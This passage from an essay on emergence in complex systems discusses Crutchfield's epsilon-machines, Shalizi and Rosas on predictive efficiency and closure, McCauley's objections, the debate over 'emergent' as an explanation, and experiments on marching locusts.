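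The procedure does not fully explain innovation. One can look for repeated groups of states mechanically, but someone still has to think of adding a counter or a stack. Crutchfield admits that nobody has a complete list of such components, so innovation includes a small element of "undetermined discovery". That element may not be so small, since adding the counter turned an infinite model into a finite one.

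The change of class also takes place in the observer's models, because the logistic map follows the same one-line rule at every value of r. Someone who knew the rule and was willing to do the calculations would never need a stack. Much later, Crutchfield described his field to Quanta Magazine as "just a muddle". Other researchers have used his methods to look for definitions that compare one level of a system with another.

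### Shalizi's predictive efficiency

Cosma Shalizi, a collaborator of Crutchfield's, proposed such a definition in his doctoral thesis in 2001. It uses a third quantity, the excess entropy E, which is the amount of information that the past gives about the future. E is never larger than C, because an observer may have to remember more than turns out to be useful. Shalizi's predictive efficiency is the ratio

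e = E / C.

For the alternating series, E and C are both 1, so all of the stored information is useful. In the series where a 1 follows every 0 and a coin toss decides the symbol after every 1, an observer's uncertainty about the next symbol is 0.92 bits if they ignore the past and 0.67 bits if they remember it. Remembering the past therefore reduces the uncertainty by about 0.25 bits, and the efficiency is 0.25/0.92, or about 0.27.

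Shalizi defines a process as emergent if it derives from another process, for example by coarse-graining, and has a higher predictive efficiency than the original. The definition is meant for cases like the temperature and pressure of a gas. Tracking every molecule takes an enormous amount of information, little of which helps predict the molecules much later, whereas most of what one knows about the temperature now helps predict the temperature later.

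For the same agents, whether the average m is emergent can depend on how often an observer records their opinions. If the observer records the opinions of 500 copying agents with b = 1.2 after every choice, at most one opinion changes between records, so nearly all the information in the full list of opinions helps to predict the next list. The list's efficiency is about 0.99 and that of m is about 0.84, so m is not emergent. If the observer records opinions only once every three rounds, most agents have chosen again between records. The list then contains about 330 bits, of which about two are useful for prediction, so its efficiency is below 0.01. The average contains about seven bits, of which about one is useful, so its efficiency is 0.16 and m is emergent.

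One could accept this and say that temperature, too, is a useful variable only over times much longer than those between molecular collisions. The definition has a more awkward consequence for deterministic systems. If such a system has a finite number of states, its complete present state fixes its future exactly. In the long run everything one has to remember is useful, so e is already 1 and no coarse-graining can improve on it. Shalizi's definition identifies descriptions that are worth using, and by that standard nothing on a finite grid in the Game of Life could be emergent relative to a full record of the cells, though Bedau used this game as his main example of emergence.

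### Collective levels that predict themselves

In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) ask whether a collective level contains everything that matters for its own future. They compare such a level to software. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b, but not on what individual electrons in the transistors are doing.

Let X be the detailed process and Z a coarse-graining of it. An observer can predict the future of Z from the past of Z alone or from the whole past of X. Z is informationally closed if both give the same amount of information:

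I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z).

I is the mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Rosas and colleagues also define causal closure by comparing two machines. One is the ordinary epsilon-machine of Z. The other, which they call an upsilon-machine, groups together detailed pasts of X that give the same predictions for Z. Z is causally closed if the states of the two machines correspond one to one, so that every difference in X's past that matters for predicting Z also appears in Z's own past. They prove that Z is causally closed exactly when it is informationally closed.

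The copying agents satisfy this criterion because m summarises their opinions without loss. To steer the group's average, we need only change its current value, and it does not matter which agents we persuade.

Closure fails easily, however, when agents respond only to their neighbours. Suppose six agents form a ring, and at each step one agent, picked at random, copies one of its two neighbours, also picked at random. If the opinions around the ring are +++−−−, the next step changes m with probability 1/3, because only the four agents at the boundaries have a neighbour who disagrees, and each is equally likely to copy the neighbour who agrees. If the opinions are +−+−+−, every agent disagrees with both neighbours, so m is certain to change. The average m is zero in both rings, so m alone does not give the best prediction of its own future.

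A similar qualification applies to one of the paper's own examples, in which Rosas and colleagues show that the energy of an Ising model is causally closed. They assume that swapping any two spins leaves the energy unchanged, which requires each spin to interact equally with all the others. The copying agents meet this condition, but a grid in which each spin interacts mainly with its neighbours does not.

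Some systems have several closed levels. The paper describes a walker that moves at random through a network of groups of closely linked points. All links within groups have one strength, and all links between groups have another, much weaker one. Knowing which group the walker is in now is enough to predict which group it will be in next. If two of the groups have 10 points and three have 20, knowing only the size of the current group is enough to predict the size of the next. Simon's building is a similar case, but his room temperatures follow their own law only approximately. The criterion as defined requires exact equality, so few natural systems are likely to satisfy it.

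Closed levels can also save computation. In a model of refugees who move between locations, the computation needed to simulate every person grows in proportion to the number of people. Under certain conditions, one can calculate how many people will be at each location from the present numbers alone, and the computation needed then depends mainly on the number of locations.

A closed level can still be trivial. If part of a system is pure noise, that part is closed, since nothing helps to predict it. Rosas and colleagues identify such cases from the epsilon-machine of each closed level. The machine for pure noise has a single state, so they classify that level as computationally trivial. They illustrate the difference between trivial and non-trivial levels with rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. Under one rule, each cell becomes 1 if the sum of itself and its two neighbours is odd, and 0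 if it is even. Whether the row contains an odd or even number of 1s then never changes, so the system stores this one bit permanently. Under another rule, which sums each cell and only one neighbour, the number of 1s is always even after the first step, whatever the starting row, so whether it is odd or even stores no information.

Even with this refinement, the criterion does not require the parts to interact, which is a more important problem. In another example from the paper, gas molecules move between two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule changes chambers with a fixed probability, regardless of where the others are. The number of molecules in a chamber is a closed level with a non-trivial machine. If the probability of moving is one half, this is exactly the copying model at b = 0, where every agent tosses a coin. So m counts as emergent in this sense whether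 the agents drift into agreement or ignore one another.

Rosas and colleagues can reply that they want to find levels that one can predict and control without knowing the details, and that the number of molecules in a chamber is such a level. This aim is reasonable, but finding out whether agents influence one another requires another test. One candidate is synergy, the information that several parts together carry about an outcome and that none carries alone.

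### What depends on the observer

In his abstract, Crutchfield calls the detection of emergence "inherently subjective, though essential". McCauley objects to this outlook, which he calls postmodernist. But Crutchfield's method leaves less room for opinion than the word "subjective" suggests. If we have decided what to record and know the probabilities of all possible records, the causal states are fixed, so any two people who follow the definition must arrive at the same epsilon-machine.

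The complexity depends on what the instrument records. In the logistic map at r = 3.3, an instrument that shows whether x is above or below one half gives a record with a complexity of one bit. An instrument that shows only whether x is above 0.9, which it never is, gives a constant record with zero complexity.

How much order an observer finds also depends on the observer's memory. Someone who cannot remember any symbols will take the series without two 0s in a row for tosses of a biased coin, and so mistake a quarter of a bit of order per symbol for noise. The mistake depends on the observer, but its size for a given memory is a fact about the series. Similarly, a property can be emergent relative to one theory and not to another, as Hempel and Oppenheim argued, without its emergence being a matter of taste.

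Intrinsic emergence only partly achieves its aim of removing the need for an outside observer. The traders are the observers, and each has an internal model of the market. But Crutchfield uses "model" broadly. A trader's model need not be a picture or a set of equations, and an outsider may have to infer it from how the trader responds to events. So although the traders' use of prices does not depend on the outsider, which model they are said to have may depend on how the outsider describes their behaviour.

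Rosas and colleagues reduce the observer's role in a different way. Crutchfield had complained that researchers guess patterns and then verify them. In principle, one can instead test every possible coarse-graining of a system to see which are closed. The number of coarse-grainings rises from 52 for a process with five possible values to 115,975 for one with ten, but algorithms for finding closed levels can avoid checking them all. Someone still has to decide what counts as the detailed level, and the results reliably identify causes only if the observer has recorded everything relevant at that level.

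### McCauley's objections

McCauley's objections to Crutchfield are part of his broader claim that there are no clear examples of emergent dynamics. He finds it interesting that a system can become capable of more computation as a parameter changes, but says this happens within existing dynamics. The equation of the logistic map is the same before and after the onset of chaos, so no new law of motion has appeared.

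Crutchfield's defenders can accept this, because he was describing how the system's behaviour stores and produces information, not claiming that the logistic map acquires a new equation. The equation determines how this happens but does not make it obvious. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, has similarly argued that a full explanation of cognition will need both computational and dynamical ideas. Another of Crutchfield's examples comes closer to what McCauley is asking for. In a row of cells known as rule 54, filtering out the regular background reveals several types of particle that travel along the row and interact when they meet. Laws for these particles need not mention individual cells, but they still follow from the rule for the cells, so the example shows at most weak emergence. It refutes McCauley only if a law can be new despite being derivable from an older one.

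McCauley's more technical objection is that Crutchfield assumes a generating partition. Such a partition divides a system's possible states into labelled regions so that a long enough record of labels determines the starting state as precisely as we like. Dividing the logistic map's states at one half gives such a partition. McCauley points out that some systems have none, such as the maps that the physicist Cristopher Moore devised in 1990 and 1991. These maps operate on only a few numbers but can carry out any computation that a computer can.

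A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. To turn one into a map, we can store the tape in the binary digits of two numbers, with u holding everything to the left of the machine's reading head and v everything from the head to the right. Suppose that u is 0.01 and v is 0.1011 in binary, which are 0.25 and 0.6875 in ordinary decimals. To move the head one place to the right, we take the first digit of v, here a 1, and put it at the front of u:

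v → 2v − 1 = 0.375, or 0.011 in binary

u → (u + 1)/2 = 0.625, or 0.101 in binary.

Simple arithmetic on two numbers can therefore move the head along the tape, and a few similar rules can write symbols and change the machine's internal state. The machine stops when the pair of numbers enters a certain region, and Turing showed that no general method can predict whether a machine will ever stop. In ordinary chaos, predictions fail because we don't know the starting state exactly, but with Moore's maps no general method of long-range prediction exists even if we do know it. An ordinary record need not reveal the starting state, because if the head never visits some part of the tape, what is written there never affects what the head reads.

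The objection limits what we can learn about the underlying system from an epsilon-machine, but the machine can still be defined, because causal states depend only on the probabilities of the recorded symbols. Crutchfield says that his reconstructed machines describe the system together with the measuring instrument, and describe the system by itself only when the partition is good enough. Without a generating partition, we can still look for the best predictor of the record. For one of Moore's maps, that predictor may need a machine as powerful as a general-purpose computer, and there is no guarantee that an observer will find it. Every method of learning from data has this problem, and McCauley himself doubts that anyone could identify such a system from a series of measurements.

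McCauley also objects that Crutchfield allows only for stationary noise, whose statistics do not change over time. The observer estimates the probabilities of what follows a given past by combining the occasions on which that past occurred, which works only if the probabilities were the same each time. McCauley argues that market data violate this condition because the spread of returns keeps growing and because the ordinary buyers and sellers who supply the noise can suddenly disappear in a crash.

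We can sometimes build an epsilon-machine even when the spread of a quantity keeps growing. In a simple model of share prices, the price changes each day by a random percentage, always drawn from the same distribution. The range of possible prices widens without limit, but the daily percentage changes are stationary, so we can build the machine from them. Similarly, the average opinion of the copying agents has different statistics at the start of a run than it does later, but the probability of moving from one value to another never changes. Rosas and colleagues rely on this kind of stability when they identify levels that stay closed whatever the initial conditions.

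The reply fails if the rule itself changes. McCauley thinks this happens in markets, and also that the size of the random changes depends on earlier returns as well as on time. Dependence on earlier returns is compatible with causal states, since these returns are part of the past, but a changing rule is compatible only if we can find out what causes the changes and include it in the record. Crutchfield assumes roughly steady conditions while an observer is improving a model of a given class. Markets are therefore an unfortunate choice as his leading example of intrinsic emergence, since he gives no epsilon-machine for one and it is doubtful whether his method would work there.

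Finally, McCauley imagines applying the method to the orbits that Kepler described. The result would be a trivial automaton that repeats the same cycle forever. For example, if we record the Earth's position once a day and treat the year as exactly 365 days, we get 365 causal states and a C of about 8.5 bits, but we can't infer anything about the orbit of Mars from them. Newton started from the same orbits and found the law of gravity, and astronomers later used his mechanics to predict the existence of Neptune.

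McCauley considers the reply that Crutchfield wanted to classify complexity, not discover equations of motion. The reply is correct, and low complexity is the right result for a planet that repeats its orbit. But an epsilon-machine summarises only one series of measurements, made under particular conditions, while Newton's law also covers planets that nobody has observed. A researcher could have a perfect epsilon-machine for a group of agents and still not know what would happen if the group were twice as large.

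McCauley then asks whether the method can teach us anything unexpected about real data, and why nobody tries it on markets. Crutchfield's worked examples do not answer these questions, because he already knew the rule that produced each series. Rosas and colleagues also use models with known rules as their case studies, although they cite empirical studies that used related measures of information.

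## McCauley's denial that there are clear examples

McCauley makes his general argument about emergence in a few pages near the end of an essay he wrote in 2004 for a book on computability in economics, published in 2005. The essay is mainly about how economists could find mathematical laws that stand up to data. He discusses emergence because many people who study complex systems hope to find such laws in a different way.

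### What he denies and what he grants

Some researchers who study complex models expect to discover new, "emergent" dynamics. By dynamics McCauley means laws of motion, which describe how something will change from its present state. The laws these researchers hope for would hold at large scales, go beyond physics, and be impossible to derive systematically from what happens at smaller scales. McCauley replies that so far "no one has produced an empirically relevant or even theoretically clear example". He illustrates the researchers' hope with the wish of many Darwinists to understand evolution without the details of genetics. McCauley (1997) had already mocked claims that chaos and complexity provide new holistic paradigms for science.

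McCauley accepts symmetry breaking and pattern formation at a bifurcation as clear ideas, and credits Haken with examples. He also calls genes and the genetic code "a clear example of emergent phenomena". But he objects that later writers call systems self-organised even when no symmetry seems to break. A pendulum with friction comes to rest at its lowest point, and if reaching a stable equilibrium counts as self-organisation, he sees no need for the "fancy phrase".

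McCauley does not think that emergence is an empty idea, though his critics could give that impression. In *Econophysics and Economic Complexity*, the economist J. Barkley Rosser (2008) places him among the writers who want to define complexity by computational difficulty and who ridicule emergence as vague. In Rosser's summary, McCauley considers emergence unscientific because it involves no invariance principle. Rosser cites a 2004 work, which may be McCauley's book *Dynamics of Markets*, but the summary does not fit the essay, where McCauley describes genes as both emergent and approximately invariant.

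McCauley does complain that "emergence" means different things to different people. *The Re-emergence of "Emergence"* (2002), a review of the term's history and its use in evolutionary theory, had also found "radically varying interpretations" of it.

### The argument

McCauley doesn't number his steps, but his reasoning comes to this:

- The science that complexity theorists promise needs new laws of motion at large scales.
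- To find such laws, one first has to find objects that stay approximately the same over the distances and times in question.
- Some supposed examples of emergence, such as clusters of suburbs, do not stay the same.
- Genes do, but no new equations of motion have come with them.

McCauley concludes that emergence "does not guarantee the appearance of new laws of motion". If he is right about genes, that one case is enough to show this. His claim that nobody has a clear example of emergent dynamics is much broader, and to support it he would have to go through the candidates, but he discusses only a few.

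### Sciences without laws of motion

A science of emergent things probably does not need new laws of motion, and McCauley himself gives a reason to think so. He describes a standard cell biology textbook as thick, impressive and free of equations. He also mentions Robert Weinberg's account of the five or six independent mutations needed to produce a tumour that spreads. Biologists discovered such things by isolating causes in repeatable experiments, the method he recommends to everyone. He quotes Ivar Giæver, a physicist who moved into biophysics, as saying that "Either they are right or we are right", and that in the second case someone should put equations in the textbook. But knowing which mutations lead to a tumour is useful even without an equation for the tumour's growth.

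Some of the mathematics of emergence has no laws of motion. The formula for the giant cluster in a random network, for example, does not involve time, and it would be odd to exclude it from the study of emergence for that reason. McCauley's requirement of laws of motion is fair only to people who have promised new dynamics, but those are the people he is addressing.

### What has to stay the same

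McCauley takes the idea of invariance from the physicist Eugene Wigner. Newton's laws are the same at every place and time, in every direction, and in every laboratory moving at constant velocity. If they were not, the same experiment could give different results in different years, and nobody could work out the laws even if they existed. McCauley rejects holism for a similar reason. If every part of the world strongly affected every other part, we could never study anything in isolation and would discover little or nothing systematic.

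He then applies the idea to objects. A planet keeps its mass as it moves, so astronomers can follow it and ask what bends its path. A cluster of suburbs, however, changes significantly over the distances and times a geographer would want to study. If two suburbs merge and a third loses half its residents, there may be no good way to decide which later cluster is the same as which earlier one.

This is a sensible warning, but a law can exist without stable objects. The average opinion of the copying agents changes constantly, yet we can write an equation for it because the agents' rule stays the same. Similarly, a geographer could record how many people live in each square kilometre instead of following clusters. Those numbers may or may not obey a stable rule, and we can't tell which from the fact that suburbs merge.

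McCauley's own market model is an example. Let x be the return on a share, measured from its long-term trend. In his model, x moves at random, and the strength D of the random movements depends on how far x has already strayed. If gains and losses are equally likely, the rule is approximately

D = b²[1 + |x| / (b√t)],

where t is the time since the start and b is a constant. Suppose b is 1 per cent when we measure time in days. After 25 days, b√t is 5 per cent, so a share whose return is 10 percentage points from the trend has a D three times as large as a share that is exactly on it. As a result, the probability of a return falls off as exp(−|x|/(b√t)), and large gains and losses are much more common than in a bell curve. A return more than four standard deviations from the trend has a probability of about 0.35 per cent, compared with 0.006 per cent for a bell curve. McCauley adds another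 term for the most extreme returns.

He calls these dynamics "completely new" and compares his equations to a mean-field approximation of a complex system of interacting agents, in which an average influence replaces the many individual ones. This looks very much like emergent dynamics, because he found a law of change for a collective variable in price data without deriving it from any law about traders.

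McCauley would probably answer that his market model is new only in that nobody had proposed such a model before, and that it is not a law of nature. He expects every market model to fail at some unknown time, and says that his equations do not apply in a crash, when the ordinary buyers and sellers disappear. These limits are a good reason not to rank the model with Newton's laws. But prices are no more invariant than suburbs, and he still found a rule for them that, by his account, had fitted financial data since at least 1990. He needed the rule to stay the same only long enough to test it.

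### Genes and their equations

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called bases, which a cell reads three at a time. There are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible triplets, and most of them stand for one of the twenty building blocks of proteins. McCauley loosely calls the four bases genes. A gene is a much longer stretch of DNA, but his point also holds for genes, because copying errors are so rare (about one per hundred million bases per generation in humans) that a gene can remain recognisable for a very long time.

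Genes are therefore the sort of object that could have laws of motion. McCauley says we know of no new equations describing genetics, cell biology or cancer, and that scientists can calculate only some aspects of them, using quantum mechanics, classical mechanics or chemical kinetics.

Population genetics seems to contradict him. Suppose that individuals with a certain variant of a gene leave 1 + s offspring for every one that the others leave, and that offspring inherit their parent's variant. If p is the share of the population with the variant, its share in the next generation is

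p′ = p(1 + s) / (1 + sp).

If s is 0.01, the variant takes about 460 generations to spread from one per cent of the population to half of it. The equation has no term for molecules, and p describes a whole population.

McCauley could reply that this equation comes from counting offspring, so it is not new relative to facts about individuals. He could add that s depends on the environment, so it is not a constant of nature, and that the equation does not explain its value. Both replies are fair, but the first replaces the original complaint, that genes have no equations of their own, with the complaint that their equations can be derived from facts about individuals.

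McCauley also appeals to the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who he thinks showed in 1944 that we can understand evolution only at the molecular level, mutation by mutation. Presumably the idea is that statistical laws are reliable when many small events average out, but a mutation is a single event in one molecule, and repeated copying can spread its effects through a species. This is a good reason not to expect a law that predicts which new forms will appear.

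It is a weaker reason to doubt that laws govern variants that already exist. If half the individuals in a population of a million have the variant above, selection raises its share by about 0.0025 in one generation. Chance typically changes the share by about 0.0005, because the individual accidents largely average out, as molecular collisions do in a gas.

### Rosser's reply

Rosser answers McCauley and his allies with bifurcation theory and theories of multi-level evolution, in a 2009 work that he summarises in the earlier paper. Bifurcation theory is a good answer to the charge of vagueness, since it can be used to identify exactly when a new kind of behaviour appears. But McCauley already accepts bifurcations, and his point about the logistic map also applies to the copying agents, since their equation is the same on both sides of the threshold.

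According to theories of multi-level evolution, natural selection can act on groups as well as individuals. Suppose there are two groups of 100 individuals. In the first, 80 help the other members, and in the second, 20 do. Each individual that does not help leaves 1 + 2h offspring, where h is the share of helpers in its group. Helping reduces an individual's own number of offspring by 0.2, so each helper leaves 0.8 + 2h.

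| | Helpers before | Helpers after | Group size after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 80 of 100 (80%) | 192 (79%) | 244 |
| Second group | 20 of 100 (20%) | 24 (18%) | 136 |
| Both together | 100 of 200 (50%) | 216 (57%) | 380 |

The share of helpers falls in each group but rises in the whole population, because the group with more helpers grows faster. If both groups had started with 50 helpers, the overall share would have fallen to 47 per cent. Predicting what will happen to the population therefore requires knowing how individuals are divided into groups.

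This is a real pattern at the level of groups, but it follows entirely from how many offspring individuals have. It is also temporary if the groups remain separate, because the share of helpers keeps falling within each group until helpers are rare everywhere. For helping to last, the groups have to keep breaking up and re-forming with unequal numbers of helpers. McCauley could say that a lasting law therefore needs a stable process of group formation, which fits his demand for invariance, and that the law would still not be new in his sense.

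Rosser also defends the economist Richard Day's definition of complexity, under which a system is dynamically complex if its own workings do not lead it to a fixed point, a repeating cycle, or an explosion or implosion. Rosser is right that this separates complex systems from others fairly clearly, but it does not separate emergent systems from others. A very large group of copying agents settles at a fixed point and so is not complex, although it has developed an order that its members lack. The logistic map is complex when it is chaotic, but it consists of a single number and has no interacting parts.

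### A dilemma about fluids

Fluid dynamics is perhaps the best candidate for a clear example of emergent dynamics. The velocity of a thin layer of water is the average velocity of an enormous number of molecules. If water flows in parallel layers with nothing pushing it along, and u is the velocity at height y, then

∂u/∂t = ν ∂²u/∂y².

The left side is the rate at which a layer's velocity changes. The right side is positive if the layer moves more slowly than the average of its neighbours and negative if it moves faster, so each layer drags the next towards its own speed. The number ν is the fluid's viscosity divided by its density. For water between two fixed plates one centimetre apart, the equation predicts that the flow will lose almost two thirds of its speed in about ten seconds.

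The law is new in several respects. No single molecule has a viscosity. The laws for molecular collisions work equally well forwards and backwards in time, whereas the flow between the plates only dies away. If we change ν, the same equation covers both air and honey, which have quite different molecules.

Physicists can nevertheless derive the equation for a thin gas. Molecules wander between layers and carry their momentum with them, and this slows the fast layers and speeds up the slow ones. The resulting viscosity is approximately

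η = ⅓ρvλ,

where ρ is the gas's density, v is the average speed of a molecule and λ is the average distance it travels between collisions. If we double the density, this distance halves, so the viscosity stays the same. James Clerk Maxwell derived this surprising result in 1860 and later confirmed it by experiment. The calculation is much harder for liquids, and engineers usually just measure their viscosity.

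McCauley can reject fluid dynamics as an example because physicists have derived it from the behaviour of molecules, which means it is not the kind of law that complexity theorists hope for. If someone instead offers a law that nobody has derived, a sceptic can reply that a derivation may still be found, as it was for the specific heats of solids. No underived law is generally accepted as an example.

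*The Contradiction at the Heart of Complexity Science* raises a related puzzle. It argues that a true and complete model of the world at one time cannot explain how the world later becomes qualitatively different, even though qualitative change does happen. This overlooks cases like the heated layer of fluid, where the same equations cover both the still fluid and the rolling cells. One could insist that a change is qualitative only if nobody could derive it from the earlier model. But then it is no longer obvious that qualitative change happens, and the argument needs an example.

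### Could anyone meet the demand?

McCauley may have mentioned an example of emergence himself. He says physicists do not yet understand how Newtonian mechanics "emerges" from quantum mechanics in a mathematically consistent way. Quantum objects can be in a combination of states, which produces interference effects that we do not see in billiard balls or planets. Something has to destroy these effects before Newton's laws can apply. Many physicists think random disturbances from the surroundings do this, but McCauley thinks this explanation begs the question.

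If McCauley is right, Newtonian mechanics satisfies all of his conditions: it holds at large scales, it applies to objects with invariant masses and charges, experiments have confirmed it very precisely, and nobody has systematically derived it from the level below. He could exclude it because complexity theorists were looking for laws beyond physics, but then his denial depends partly on which subject a law belongs to. Physicists who accept the explanation from random disturbances can instead group Newton's laws with fluid dynamics, as laws that have been derived.

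The case for a new law would be stronger if electrons in living cells were found to move differently from what physicists predict, by an amount that depended on how the cell was organised. The case would then rest on a measurement rather than a failed derivation. The British emergentists needed this kind of evidence to answer Pepper, but nobody has found any.

Even then, a physicist could add this tendency to the laws for electrons, just as one can count the power to form silver chloride among the properties of silver. Someone could meet the demand in principle, but only if both sides agreed beforehand on what counts as a law of the parts, for example whatever one can learn from experiments on small numbers of particles outside living things.

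A weaker standard might count a derived law as new if it leaves out the details of the parts, covers systems with different parts, and makes predictions without simulating the parts. Fluid dynamics easily meets this standard. McCauley accepts that phenomena at a critical point depend approximately on symmetry and the number of dimensions alone, but he says that no such principles are known for systems far from equilibrium, except at the transition to chaos.

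By this standard, McCauley is wrong that there is no theoretically clear example. He may be right by his own standard, but fluid dynamics, one of the most successful theories of collective behaviour, fails it too, so failing it is not much of a criticism of complexity research. His complaint about method is more persuasive. He doubts that anyone will find new laws by playing with computer models that have no basis in data, and he wants predictions that could turn out to be false. Researchers can make such predictions whether or not someone later derives their law.

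### Emergence as an explanation

Other critics object to what people try to do with the idea of emergence. Israel (2005), in *The Science of Complexity*, argues that the hope of replacing reductionism with concepts such as emergence is fallacious. He thinks the science of complexity is itself reductionist, and even more restrictive than classical science when it claims to treat physical, biological and social problems in a single way. McCauley similarly says that people who describe everything as a network are trying to reduce the world to nodes and links. We can accept both points and still call fluid flow emergent, because doing so doesn't require giving up the mechanics of molecules.

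Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, objects to using "emergence" as an explanation in *The Futility of Emergence* (2007). He accepts "emerges from" if a specific model follows, as when someone says that chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms and can give the theory of those interactions. He objects to saying that intelligence is "an emergent phenomenon" as if that explained it. He argues that someone who accepts this claim can make no new predictions, but may stop being curious. He suggests replacing "emergent" with "magical" and checking whether the sentence conveys any less.

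The copying agents illustrate his point. We learn very little about how the group will behave from the claim that agreement is an emergent property of it. We learn more from the prediction that, in a large group, agents that copy with a strength of 1.2 will end up about 83 per cent on one side, and we could test that prediction and find it wrong.

Yudkowsky also complains that the usual definition, on which large-scale behaviour arises from the interaction of many small parts, covers everything larger than a quark. Rosser offers a possible exception by distinguishing the complex, which forms a higher-order whole, from the merely complicated. He thinks Frederic Pryor's study of the many links between sectors of the American economy shows only that a table of those links would be very large and have few zeros. But applying the distinction requires defining a higher-order whole, which is as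 hard as defining emergence.

A writer who uses the name DragonGod defends the word "emergent" in *Reply to The Futility of Emergence*. DragonGod calls a property emergent if it arises from the interactions of the parts and no part has it to any degree. If consciousness is an emergent property of the brain, then single neurons are not conscious at all, and finding a slightly conscious neuron would refute the claim. DragonGod compares "emergent" to "recursive", which describes a procedure that applies itself to smaller versions of the same problem. Knowing that a sorting method is recursive doesn't explain how it works, but it narrows the possibilities.

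The comparison is good, but making it concedes most of Yudkowsky's point, since calling a method "recursive" doesn't explain how it sorts a list. The definition also has a familiar weakness. A commenter on the *Reply* points out that it would make weighing more than a kilogram an emergent property of a human brain, because no neuron weighs that much. DragonGod excludes mass because every particle has some, but whether a neuron lacks a property or just has too little of it can depend on how we describe the property.

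"Recursive" also has a settled meaning, unlike "emergent". Another commenter quotes Yudkowsky's 2009 reply to the programmer Eric Raymond, who had defended the word. Yudkowsky said that each defender told him it had a useful meaning, and that it was "a different meaning every time". Raymond takes "intelligence is emergent" to mean that no account of intelligence could use only neurons and groups of neurons as its explanatory units. Agreement among the copying agents is not emergent by Raymond's definition, since the agents and their rule explain it completely, but it is emergent by DragonGod's, because no agent can agree on its own.

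In May 2026 a reader, Bry Willis, commented on IAI's *Emergence explains nothing and is bad science* that the word "emergence" is legitimate when it points to a mechanism but bad science when it is used in place of one. Yudkowsky's essay allows for the same distinction. Someone who calls a traffic jam emergent can satisfy both Willis and Yudkowsky by explaining how drivers react to the cars in front and at what traffic density those reactions produce a jam.

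## Candidate examples in animals, people and traffic

Locusts, starlings, drivers and festival crowds are promising cases for checking McCauley's claim that nobody has a clear example of emergence. Researchers have filmed them closely enough to compare what the members do with what the group does.

### Four tests

A clear example should pass four tests:

- Measurement: researchers have measured a collective variable in a real group, and not only in a simulation.
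- Onset: order appears when some quantity passes a threshold, or the group breaks a symmetry.
- Persistence: the collective object lasts while its members change places, or while some leave and others join.
- Prediction: a law for the group correctly predicts something that nobody used to build the law.

The onset test is used to look for signs that the members affect one another. People on a street open their umbrellas together when it starts to rain, but each person is responding to the rain. If only the spacing between members has changed, a sudden change in their behaviour probably comes from their interactions. The test is not enough by itself, since a falling pencil also breaks a symmetry.

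The persistence test comes from McCauley's point that clusters of suburbs do not stay the same. The prediction test is the most demanding. Almost any law with enough adjustable parameters will fit the existing data, so it must also predict something else correctly. Rizi similarly says that emergence is present when a coarse-grained description still predicts well after we discard most of the detail.

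None of the four tests requires that the law be impossible to derive from the behaviour of the members, since that would exclude even fluid dynamics. A critic can therefore accept that a case passes all four and still deny that it is emergent. More data will not resolve that objection, because it concerns the definition of emergence. Critics can also dispute the evidence, for example by arguing that the law is wrong or that there are too few measurements.

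### Marching locusts

Young desert locusts cannot fly, but they march together in large bands. The best-known experiment on them tested an idea from physics. In 1995 Tamás Vicsek and colleagues published a model of particles that all move at the same speed. At each step, every particle looks at the others within a certain distance and follows a simple rule:

new direction = average direction of neighbours + random error.

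The order parameter is the polarisation

Φ = |v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N| / (N·v),

where v₁ to v_N are the velocities of the N particles, added as arrows, and v is their common speed. If all the particles move in the same direction, Φ is 1. For two particles moving at right angles it is 0.71, and for two moving in opposite directions it is 0. When the errors are large or the particles are sparse, a large group has a Φ close to zero. With smaller errors or more particles, the group starts to move in a common direction, although the rule does not favour any. *Emergent collective dynamics of microrobotic swarms in viscoelastic media* calls this the canonical minimal example of local alignment producing collective motion.

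If this is how animals behave, a group should switch quite suddenly from disorder to order as it becomes denser. Buhl, Sumpter and colleagues tested this prediction in *From disorder to order in marching locusts* (2006) by filming different numbers of young locusts in a ring-shaped arena. The arena was 80 centimetres wide, according to BioEd Online's *When locusts swarm en masse*. Locusts on a ring can march in only two directions, so the group's alignment is much like the average opinion of the copying agents, with clockwise and anticlockwise in place of +1 and −1.

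At low densities the locusts milled around. At about 25 per square metre, or only about ten insects in this arena, they began to march around the ring together. Now and then the whole group reversed direction for no apparent reason.

Such reversals can happen without an outside cause. In *The Two Faces of Emergence in Economics*, Kuperberg describes a simulation, based on work by the economist Alan Kirman, in which ants collect food from two equally good sources and can convert ants they meet to their own source. With a conversion rate of 75 per cent, the share of ants at one source still swung widely after 15,000 steps. Kuperberg warns that an economist who saw only these results might mistake the swings for business cycles and look for a cause in the economy as a whole.

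The locusts pass the measurement and onset tests. The experiment could not test persistence properly, because the ring had no exit and the same insects marched throughout. The locusts seem to pass the prediction test, since physicists had predicted the sudden change before anyone looked for it in locusts, though they had predicted only a threshold, not its value of about 25 locusts per square metre.

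A more serious problem comes from *The behavioral mechanisms governing collective motion in swarming locusts* (2025), in which Sayin, Couzin-Fuchs and colleagues report that locusts do not explicitly align with their neighbours, the one thing that every particle in Vicsek's model does. They combined field and laboratory work with virtual reality, in which a freely moving locust responds to a computer-generated swarm. Iain Couzin, who worked on both this study and the 2006 experiment, explains in the Max Planck Society's *Rewriting the rules of locust swarms* that it is very hard to infer how animals interact when they all influence one another. A virtual swarm removes this difficulty because the researchers decide what it does.

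Locusts turn to follow moving dots by a reflex that stabilises their view, but Sayin and colleagues found that this reflex does not govern how locusts respond to one another. They propose instead that each locust's nervous system represents the directions of the neighbours it sees, and that competition between these directions determines which way the locust moves. Christina Kurzthaler, a physicist quoted by Wright (2025), thinks that adding such decisions to physical models is promising.

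If they are right, physicists correctly predicted the threshold from a false rule. This could count in favour of emergence, because it suggests that quite different individual rules lead to the same group behaviour. But it also means that a successful prediction about a group is weak evidence for the rule behind it. *Onset of collective motion in locusts is captured by a minimal model* (Dyson, Yates and colleagues, 2015) attributes the effects of density to the randomness of having a limited number of animals. Its model describes the data well, but the researchers obtained the parameters by fitting.

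The critic's best answer is therefore that locusts show a threshold but that nobody has yet established the law behind it. This answer is empirical, and further experiments could overturn it.

### Turning starlings

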